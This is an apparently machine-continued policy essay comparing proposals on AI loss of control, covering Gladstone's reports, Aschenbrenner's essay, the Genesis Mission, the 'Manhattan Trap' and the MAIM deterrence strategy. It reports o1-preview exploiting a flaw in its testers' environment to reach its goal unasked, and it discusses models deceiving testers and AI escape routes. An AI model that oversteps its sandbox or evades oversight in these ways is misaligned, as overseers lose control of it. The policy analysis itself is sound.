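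Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. The government then required developers above a threshold to file reports but did not forbid anything, and Allen did not expect that to change without an outside shock. He also wondered whether a ban on publishing weights would simply send open-source developers to Europe.

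People who already worried about loss of control objected to the limit for a different reason. In the plan's worked example, the band in which nobody could train a model began at 10²⁵ operations, about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which was already on sale. Some of these critics liked the licensing structure but wanted any ban to start at least a hundred times higher. Harris and colleagues had said that regulators should choose their own thresholds, so the objection is to an illustration. The illustration was still unfortunate, because a number in a government-commissioned document reads like a proposal even when it is presented as an example.

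The report's evidence was thin for the recommendations it made. The most alarming material was a handful of anonymous remarks from AI company employees, and readers could not tell whether these were typical of the two hundred people consulted or came from the few who were most frightened. The case that AGI might escape control rested on arguments that specialists already knew, so informed sceptics had little reason to change their minds, though officials new to the subject could learn a lot from the report.

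Not much of the plan became policy. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about whether it had added AI to its list of risks. The United States has no AI licensing agency and no legal limit on training, and no international agency exists to verify such a limit. Gladstone AI (2024) tried again in June of that year, publishing a guide in which it asked Congress to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. By then Beall had left the company to found a political fundraising group, which hoped AI safety legislation would pass before the end of 2024, but Congress passed none.

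Two of the smaller ideas have later counterparts. The task force that President Trump announced in October 2026 has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), whereas the one proposed in 2024 was to be a step towards an agency with legal powers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a private think tank, later drafted a set of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The recommendation on chip exports was the closest to existing policy, as the US government had begun restricting those exports in October 2022, before Gladstone started work. It was also the one that affected other countries most and American developers least.

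### A plan to guard a national project

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, could work and how it could fail. The proposal was circulating at the time, including in a congressional commission's report. Harris and Harris interviewed over a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre builders. They blacked out many passages before publication.

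Gladstone's main finding was that American AI companies fail to protect their secrets. It judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading laboratories and might therefore learn of an American advance before the American government did. It found physical security no better. One former operator described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a two-billion-dollar data centre for at least six months. Gladstone concluded that the United States would have no real lead until it secured its laboratories.

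The report therefore recommends that the country make critical components at home, move sensitive research to remote sites, and actively fight espionage, with operations against Chinese AI projects from the first day. Of its 62 pages, 26 are about securing buildings, chips, software and staff, seven are about controlling the AI, and five are about who should command it.

### Control under an "imperative for speed"

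The seven pages on control start from a military need. A national project would have to produce tools that stop an adversary from doing something, which Harris and Harris called denial capabilities (the details are among the deletions). Such a tool is "useless if it behaves unpredictably" or carries out its orders with terrible side effects.

This argument would have made sense to the engineers at Sandia, who wanted bombs that always worked when ordered and never otherwise. It can also persuade a general who has no interest in AI safety. But while it gives a reason to want a system that follows orders, it gives hardly any reason to fear a misaligned one that would pass every exercise and then stop obeying once it was strong enough.

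Harris and Harris did not leave it there. They raised the possibility that nobody can control a superintelligence in any meaningful way, and wrote that this ought to weigh heavily in national strategy. As models had become more capable, they argued, they had become harder to correct. Their main example was a test of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had to retrieve a piece of text from a sealed software environment that failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testers' setup, used it to create a new environment, and got the text. Nobody had told it to. (It was still doing the task it had been given, so the episode is better evidence of unplanned means than of hostile ends.)

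Harris and Harris also asked alignment researchers how likely it was that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. Few put the chance below 10 per cent, and typical answers ran from 10 to 80 per cent. Many had raised their estimates over the previous year. The range comes from conversations with twelve current or former employees of leading laboratories. Harris and Harris saw no difference between those with a financial interest in the companies and those without, and took this as evidence that the worry was not a ploy to attract convenient regulation. Twelve people chosen through the interviewers' own network are too limited a sample to support much of a conclusion from comparing the two groups, or to establish the odds, but their answers do show that the concern was common among people close to the work.

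Several of the recommendations deal directly with misalignment. The project should contain its own models in case they act against it, track their ability to deceive, and reserve computing power and staff for control methods that might work on a superintelligence. Government should pay for this, because investors have no reason to. At least one full-time technical expert should watch for loss of control, with some authority over development and direct access to the project's leaders. The Drell panel wanted similar access for outside reviewers of nuclear weapons in 1990, but this expert would work inside the project. Leaders should also be able to halt development if technical evidence shows that control would be too difficult.

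This list of safeguards is in some ways more practical than the 2024 plan, which left most of the detail to a future agency. The trouble is that Harris and Harris surrounded it with arguments for speed. In the summary, they wrote that decisions about control must be balanced against "an imperative for speed", because China was already racing. They were optimistic that engineers could solve control "well enough for the purpose of a project like this", and said the country could not let fear of failure hold it back. The project's top priority was to establish and keep a substantial lead over China.

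"America's Superintelligence Project" gives the usual argument that a lead leaves time to be careful, but it adds that pushing on may do more harm than good if the project comes close to superintelligence before the control methods exist, a qualification that advocates of racing often omit. It even calls for better intelligence on Chinese progress so that the United States would have the choice of not building superintelligence at all.

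Harris and Harris considered a close race with unreliable controls, in which either safety or speed would have to give way. They began to name one of the best things to have in that situation, but the rest of the sentence is redacted. A long section after the passage on choosing not to build is also redacted. The missing text may contain a good answer, but the public version identifies the conflict between safety and speed without resolving it.

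Planning for a government project doesn't require this order of priorities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), written a few months later about a similar scenario, gives first priority to continuously assessing whether the project is on track to control systems smarter than people, rather than to beating China. Its second priority is staying free to turn away from rapid development if the evidence is bad.

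### What changed in fourteen months

| | February 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent catastrophe from weaponized or uncontrolled AI | Secure a lasting American lead on the way to superintelligence |
| Main adversary | Competition among AI companies | The Chinese Communist Party |
| Main remedies | Licences, limits on training, alignment research, a treaty | Secure facilities, counterintelligence, delaying Chinese projects |
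| Place of loss of control | One of two named risks | Seven of 62 pages |
| Agreement with rivals | A goal, with an agency to verify it | Dismissed until technology can verify it without trust |

Harris and Harris reported that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, but they still wanted research on chips that could prove compliance with an agreement, for use in later diplomacy.

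The change of administration may explain the emphasis and tone of Gladstone's 2025 report, but it can't explain why the Harris brothers took up the subject. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House was no longer interested in a plan for a new regulatory agency. But the brothers said they had spent twelve months on their investigation, so they began it in the spring of 2024, well before the election. Gladstone was still asking Congress to explore licensing that June, so for a while the company seems to have been working on both licensing and the subject of the later report.

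New evidence about China explains more of the change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and a Chinese state bank announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure. Harris and Harris put this at $275 billion, adjusting for China's lower prices (it is about $137 billion at exchange rates), and thought it could be a first move towards a national superintelligence programme. The spending is weak evidence of that, since a country might want data centres for many reasons. The brothers also reported that the evidence about control had grown more worrying. If evidence alone had determined the emphasis, control should have received more attention too.

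The two reports addressed different questions. For the 2024 report, a nonproliferation bureau had asked what could go wrong with AI and what the government should do about it. The 2025 report studied how to run a secret national project, a subject bound to take many pages on guards and supply chains, so the number of pages on each topic is poor evidence of what the brothers cared about. The people they consulted probably affected the emphasis too. In 2024 they held workshops with government experts on weapons of mass destruction, who were used to treaties and inspections, while the later report relies heavily on people whose profession is attacking and defending things.

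The brothers may have changed their minds, though there are signs of continuity. While they were researching the 2024 plan, a laboratory employee privately urged them to recommend nationalization, which they thought too extreme at the time. They had always worried about theft, but they gave up the hope that a treaty could slow everyone down.

### Beall's two races

Beall, who was not an author of the 2025 report, faced the same administration and the same news from China but reached a different view of the race. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk given in Washington that May, Beall (2025) distinguished two contests. The first is the familiar rivalry with China for commercial and military advantage, which Beall said America should win. The second is the race to AGI or superintelligence, in which humanity competes against time and its own creations, and which Beall said could be "only survived".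 Beall argued that the United States would probably need a grand bargain with China and an AGI treaty, that it should fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that nationalization might be necessary as an extraordinary measure.

On 25 June 2025 Beall took the argument to Congress as a lobbyist for the AI Policy Network, testifying at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on why American AI must lead. The transcript, the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records a more cautious version of the argument. Beall asked for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for weaponization. Beall also said that if powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, the country should consider "a narrow dialogue with China" on reducing the risk, but assured the members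 that this was not an offer of friendship and that America would go on competing vigorously.

This condition is a weakness because talks that start only when uncontrollable systems look imminent would start when there is least time for them and each side is closest to the advantage it seeks. Verification methods also take years to develop, as Harris and Harris had noted.

The two races are also hard to keep apart because the same companies compete in both, with the same chips and often the same models. Beall wanted to win the commercial race through "deregulation and acceleration", which would presumably speed up the dangerous race too. The distinction works better for some measures than others. Getting existing models to soldiers faster need not bring superintelligence any closer, but removing limits on the companies that train new models might.

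The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by declaring that "We are in a new Cold War". Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting machines that had broken free of human control. He went straight on to warn of a different danger, that China would use AGI to spy on Americans and suppress them. He then argued that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, warned that the United States could fail if it gave in to its fears and slowed down. Clark (2025), speaking for the AI company Anthropic in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, called winning the race necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right".

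Legislation gives a rough measure of priorities. Moolenaar had already introduced a bill to track the location of advanced chips, and he and Krishnamoorthi introduced another that day to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. Krishnamoorthi said he was still working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values.

Some people who follow AI safety were encouraged anyway. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary by the analyst Peter Wildeford that treats the risk of any nation losing control of a superintelligence as a separate challenge from competition with China, and accepts that framing. The dialogue Beall proposed has since gained a more powerful supporter. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short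 record of the meeting adds little about what they would be.

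## Proposals for a Manhattan Project to build AGI

Others had already proposed a national superintelligence project by the time Gladstone studied how one might fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. A year later, President Trump made the same comparison in an order launching an AI programme at the Energy Department. Aschenbrenner wrote a long chapter on keeping such systems under control, but neither the commission's recommendations nor Trump's order covered the subject.

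### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* has 21 pages on alignment and 15 each on the contest with China and the government project. AI companies train their models partly by having people rate answers and favouring what they rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, so Aschenbrenner did not expect it to work on systems much smarter than people. The essay's plan was to find ways to align models somewhat smarter than people, and then have those models do much of the remaining alignment research.

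The danger would be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the AI research and make years of progress in months. According to the essay's summary, reproduced in BMann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, control is an unsolved but solvable problem, and failure during such a period could easily be catastrophic.

In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever builds superintelligence first will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because automated researchers would compress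 a century of military invention into less than a decade. He adds that the winner might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons.

The same lead would also give a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought the leading country might have to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could do either, but one only two months ahead would have no time to spare and would almost certainly keep racing. He stressed the threat from spies because a thief could pass on the key methods in a one-hour call and wipe out the lead.

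*AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay, outlines the project to protect the lead. The companies would join "voluntarily" and work for the government roughly as Boeing and Lockheed do. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a coalition of democracies would share the work, as Britain and the United States agreed to do for the atomic bomb in the 1943 Quebec Agreement.

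Aschenbrenner considered a safety treaty with China fanciful. He argued that the arms treaties of the 1980s were stable because they left each side thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that cheated by building a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a government could win the race by cheating. He therefore wanted the United States to get far ahead and offer China a deal once it was clear who would win. China would accept rules on safety and proliferation in exchange for a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

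This is a serious attempt to absorb loss of control into a security strategy. The plan treats America's own AI as a possible source of danger and would devote time and computing power to reducing it. But somebody has to choose to give up some of the lead, and the rest of the chapter gives that person strong reasons to keep it. If months could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner also wrote, a six-month pause looks reckless unless the United States is sure it is far ahead. Intelligence estimates are seldom good enough to provide that certainty. If the agencies put the lead at somewhere between four months and two years, the pause might use up a quarter of it or all of it.

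### The commission's first recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission studies how America's economic relationship with China affects national security. According to MeriTalk, it published 32 recommendations to Congress on 19 November 2024, six of them on emerging technology. The first called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the Pentagon was to treat as a national priority.

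The recommendations do not mention AI safety, alignment or evaluation. The commissioners did, however, want Congress's auditors to investigate whether the safety certificates on consumer products and medical devices from China were reliable.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That is a good reason to use AI early and widely, but a weaker reason to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state might gain its advantage by spreading AGI through its economy rather than by leading its development.

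Calling the omission of loss of control displacement would overstate it. A body that exists to watch China was always unlikely to look for dangers in American laboratories, and there is no sign that it had worked on loss of control before. Still, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, a public body was asking for a race to AGI without the pause that a lead was supposed to allow.

### What the Genesis Mission funds

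President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 24 November 2025, begins by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order sets up a science programme and does not mention AGI. The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform, train models for particular sciences, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and run parts of the research.

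It also does not mention controlling AI. Its security provisions cover classified information, supply chains, cybersecurity and the vetting of users, all of which concern theft or misuse by people. The Secretary of Energy must report to the president each year on six subjects, including the state of the platform, the research results and the partnerships with companies, but not on how the AI agents behaved.

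The Department of Energy's first list of problems to work on, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, had 26 entries. After other agencies joined, the list grew to 33 in the department's *Genesis Mission*, and it now includes childhood cancer, fusion power and "space superiority". No title on either list concerns the control or alignment of AI, although individual projects may touch on it. But the original entry on nuclear power promises to keep a human in the loop to approve decisions when AI helps to design, license and run reactors, and to finish the work at least twice as fast.

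Safety and delivery dates have long been in conflict at the weapons laboratories. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan to use AI agents to "compress the design, testing, and certification" of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The agents would work with simulations that the laboratories have already validated, which offers some protection. But an agent that quietly cuts corners when certifying a bomb part could do serious harm even if it were far from AGI, and the announcement includes no measure to prevent this.

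Funding has arrived more slowly than the comparison suggests. The American Institute of Physics noted that the order committed no money. In July 2026, more than fifteen agencies together promised over $5 billion. In October, the department awarded $159 million to twelve projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. By late November, companies had committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

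Congress has been less supportive. Both chambers turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and in November the Senate's appropriators proposed capping funding for Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, says that lack of money limits it. Lockwood, who keeps notes on the programme, thinks the department has been relabelling existing funds as Genesis money. Gil has denied a related charge, that the office is diverting money from other research, in an interview with Zhang (*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

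Genesis is therefore not the project that Aschenbrenner or the commission wanted, and a programme of applied science has no special duty to solve alignment. But the Department of Energy now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The October awards in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a larger database of RNA structures for training "SI models". An official who has spent a year funding superintelligence of that kind may not understand why people warn about it.

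### What one project could do for safety

A company that stops to investigate an alarming test result risks losing customers and staff to one that carries on. If the government brought the leading American AI developers together in a single project, it would remove that pressure, at least inside the country, because the project's director could halt the work without handing the lead to a domestic competitor. In 2024, Harris and colleagues blamed competition between companies for much of the danger, so people who worry about loss of control have a real reason to find such a project attractive.

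The director would face other pressures, though, as the officers responsible for nuclear weapons did. A project that answered to a president who had promised to beat China might be no more willing to stop than a company with a release date. It would also get less independent scrutiny than several separate laboratories, where one can find a flaw that another has missed or ignored.

Pooling the companies' chips and researchers might lengthen the American lead and give more time for alignment, though much depends on how China responds. Aschenbrenner believed that the Chinese government had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and would make extraordinary efforts once it did. An American Manhattan Project would be one of the surest ways to make it realize this sooner.

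Secure sites are the least controversial part of the case for a Manhattan Project. A guarded laboratory makes theft harder and, if designed well, could also make it harder for a model to escape. But Katzke and Futerman think that intense surveillance might put off the best researchers, and that concentrating the project in one place makes it easier to destroy in one attack. They also point out that the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

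### Katzke and Futerman's trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two premises behind a race to superintelligence and ask what else follows from them. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. If it didn't, coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments are rational, well informed, and care above all about their own survival. A government that did not understand superintelligence would have no motive to race for it.

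On these premises, each state should see the other's project as a threat to its existence and might sabotage or attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war.

1. China might not realise what is at stake. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no reason to.

2. The United States might hide its progress. That seems unlikely, given how much power, construction and equipment such a project would need.

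3. China might think it has a good chance of winning. But that means a close race, in which nobody has a safety margin.

The third possibility is the most serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan needs a two-year lead, and a lead that large and visible would make a rival desperate. Aschenbrenner saw this problem, and the offer to China is meant to solve it. But China would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be powerful enough to break it without consequence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states can be trusted that far when survival is at stake.

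They also argue that if the premises hold, losing control becomes more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would also have to become powerful very quickly, since rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. Control is hardest when progress is fast, because methods that work on one system may fail on a successor many times more capable, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. Competition also draws people and computing power away from control research.

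Finally, a project that kept control of its system would give a few people, perhaps company executives, generals or a president, power over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier, which conflicts with the project's aim of defending democracy.

The argument works only against people who hold both premises. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, and wants the United States to stay ahead in chips and software much as it does in aircraft, can accept the whole argument without changing their position. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this, and say that seeking a general technological advantage need not mean racing to superintelligence.

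### Restraint as a question of trust

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma fits better. There, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each side and a mutual race a value of 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table appears to list the two mixed outcomes in reverse, which would make restraint the best choice in every case, but the text is clear.)

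The payoffs determine how much trust a state needs to choose restraint. If it believes that the other side will hold back with probability t, restraint is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Restraint is therefore better when t exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much trust. The threshold is this low because racing alone is assumed to be almost as bad as losing, and it rises quickly with less extreme payoffs.

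Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating often see military secrets too. The problem is smaller for a technology that is easy to tell apart from civilian goods and not yet woven into the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but superintelligence might meet both, because building it with current methods would require the largest data centres in the world, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learn to split the training between many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

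Aschenbrenner, Katzke and Futerman all start from the belief that a short lead could decide everything. Aschenbrenner concludes that countries would gain too much by cheating on a treaty, but Katzke and Futerman conclude that cheating would be close to suicidal, because the cheating country would have to build the AI in a hurry. Which conclusion is right depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of the AI, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that likelihood.

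### How much risk would justify racing?

The sums in this part are an illustration, and the values are invented. Give a country's own victory a value of 1, a rival's victory a value of v, and catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose also that the country is certain to win if it races. Racing with a risk p of losing control is then worth 1 − p. If the country yields, the rival builds the system at its own risk q, and the outcome is worth v(1 − q). Racing is the better choice whenever

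p < 1 − v(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk, the greatest chance of catastrophe at which racing still looks better than the alternative.

| Alternative to racing | Its value | Tolerated risk |
|---|---|---|
| A careful rival wins (v = 0.8, q = 0) | 0.80 | 20% |
| A careless rival wins (v = 0.8, q = 30%) | 0.56 | 44% |
| An agreement worth 0.9, with a 5% risk of catastrophe | 0.855 | 14.5% |

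In the second row, a government that worries about loss of control mainly in its rival's laboratories will accept more than twice the risk in its own. Fear of an accident can therefore speed up a race. The effect of v is just as strong. If leaders come to see a rival's victory as permanent tyranny and lower v from 0.8 to 0.2, the risk they tolerate with a careful rival rises from 20 to 80 per cent, even though the technology hasn't changed. This is one way a security framing could displace concern about loss of control, even among people who take the danger seriously.

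Even an imperfect agreement cuts the tolerated risk if it offers something better than yielding. If the agreement in the table had a one-in-four chance of collapsing and leaving the careless rival to win, it would still be worth about 0.78, and the tolerated risk would be about 22 per cent, half of what it is without an agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

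Racing may also cause harms that the formula leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. If racing brought a 10 per cent chance of a war as bad as losing control, the tolerated risk in the first row would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent.

The same numbers show when each side's view of the game is correct. Suppose both countries face the choices in the second and third rows.

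- Below a risk of 14.5 per cent, racing is better whatever the other country does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 14.5 and 44 per cent, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.
- Above 44 per cent, holding back is better even if the other country races.

*The Manhattan Trap* claims that any non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval would make both the United States and China prefer restraint, but its own example points the other way. In the example, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. The government counts a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, so it goes ahead. Katzke and Futerman use the example against Sears, who had argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation. They agree, but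 reply that a state may still accept that threat to avoid one it thinks more likely.

They contrast this with Arthur Compton's remark, from the Pearl Buck article that Bethe disputed, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Few governments have ever reasoned that way. The estimates that Harris and Harris collected, typically from 10 to 80 per cent, cover all three kinds of game.

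### Safety features a central project would need

A project's leaders would have a strong incentive to believe that the probability of losing control was low, so the estimate should come from people outside the chain of command who have full access to the models and no stake in the schedule. As the Drell panel advised for nuclear weapons, the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims the system is safe.

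Leaders need to set the limit in advance, because Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would come when the project was making its fastest progress and had the most to lose by stopping. They could decide which test results would trigger a pause, how long it would last and who could end it. They could also set aside a fixed share of computing power for control research, since that share is the most likely to be cut in a race. Control methods may not carry over to much more capable systems, so the project could increase capability in limited steps and repeat the tests at each one, although this would give up some of the speed that was the reason for having a project.

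Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This would make a coup harder, but the system would sometimes resist the people in charge of it, and if its training went slightly wrong, they might be unable to correct it. It seems safer, at least at first, to have people check one another, for instance by requiring officials in different branches of government to consent before the project trains a stronger model or gives a model new powers.

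If leaders want the option of an agreement, they also need a way to prove that they have stopped. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the chips that train superintelligence away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could examine the chips without learning about the military systems. Engineers would have to plan for this before construction, because a government that has put both in the same building cannot let foreign inspectors in.

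## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

Katzke and Futerman counted sabotage among the dangers of a race to superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed making the threat of sabotage the main restraint on that race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would be ready to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, and that if governments handled these threats well, nobody would dare to race. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a country that launched its nuclear weapons could expect to be destroyed in return.

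The proposal treats one country's loss of control of AI as a security problem for all the others. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, people in China would be in as much danger as people in America, so the Chinese government would have a stake in how carefully that company worked.

### Why either outcome threatens other countries

A state racing to build superintelligence might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. If it keeps control, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and other countries would have only its promise not to use that advantage against them. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects.

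People who disagree about how hard alignment is can all accept this argument. An official who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control will fear domination, while one who thinks it will be hard to control will fear an accident. The argument also implies that promises can only partly reassure other governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival "trampling". American promises might ease that fear, but good intentions are no protection against a system that the United States cannot control. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, argues that even allies would be right to worry for this reason.

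The fear of domination depends on one country getting far ahead of the others. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that this would happen. They argued that China was only about six months behind, that it could very likely steal an American model, and that both sides could probably protect enough nuclear weapons to strike back. If they are right, the case for sabotage rests only on the fear of an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that automated AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

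Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible responses as an escalation ladder. A state would start by spying on the project and covertly sabotaging it. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja liken this to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. In the meantime, they say, governments should tell each other what they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid protecting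 their AI projects so heavily that they appear to be preparing for a race.

Besides deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors) and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces). They oppose the Manhattan Project for AI that the congressional commission had recommended four months earlier, arguing that it would invite the sabotage they describe.

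### Three routes to loss of control

*Superintelligence Strategy* covers more ways of losing control than Gladstone's 2024 plan, which was about a system that escapes every attempt to contain it.

One route to losing control of AI is gradual dependence. Companies, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that refuse fall behind. Each step makes sense to the people who take it. Eventually these organizations cannot manage without the systems and so can no longer switch them off, even though no system has resisted human control.

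Another route starts when someone deliberately releases an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) without safeguards. In this report's terms, this is misuse at first and becomes loss of control once nobody, including that person, can call the agent back.

The route that most worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million researchers. Even a tenfold overall speed-up, they argue, would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a country that began six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival started.

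*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state would lose control by default if it ran AI research at full speed with AI systems designing their own successors. The systems would work with hardly any human oversight, faster than people could check the results. The paper also argues that rivalry could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control. By comparison, Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of an atomic bomb destroying the Earth was about three in a million.

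Few other security documents of the time describe loss of control as fully as *Superintelligence Strategy* does, or make it as clear that the danger could come from the writer's own side.

### Does each remedy fit its danger?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assign one part of their strategy to each route. The last column below gives the main gap in each remedy.

| Route to loss of control | Their remedy | What the remedy misses |
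|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Deterrence | Projects that rivals cannot see or reach |
| A deliberately released agent | Nonproliferation | People with authorized access, and agents already at large |
| Gradual dependence | Competitiveness | The competition that causes it |

Deterrence gives even a government that has never heard of misalignment a reason to hold back its own companies' automated research, because a rival may sabotage the project. But it has to work before an AI escapes. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence needs an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course, and an escaped AI may do none of this.

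The threat of sabotage also restrains a project only if rivals can see it from outside, and the best-guarded projects are the hardest to see. In the same spring, Harris and Harris recommended remote sites and strong counterintelligence for an American superintelligence project. A government that took their advice would lose this outside check as its security improved. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, that protecting them would take time a developer needs for research, and that a state which hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

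Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to reach the highest of the five security levels that specialists use, since that level is meant to keep out even the best-resourced states. But foreign spies who can inspect a laboratory can also steal from it. A commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counted theft of a model as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between countries. Theft does narrow the gap, but it also gives a second government a possibly misaligned system.

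Sabotage can also make a model less safe. An attacker might insert hidden flaws during training, or claim to have done so. Delaney counts this in favour of MAIM because the United States might then stop trusting its own models for sensitive work. It might instead keep using them, unaware of the tampering.

Even a visible project goes unrestrained if no foreign government fears it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doubts this has little reason to threaten sabotage. An inspector inside the laboratory could stop work because a model had deceived its testers, but a foreign government would more often see just a large building that uses a lot of electricity. For automated research, then, MAIM mostly treats loss of control as the result of a rival's recklessness. Each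 state watches its rival's laboratories and relies on that rival to notice dangerous work in its own.

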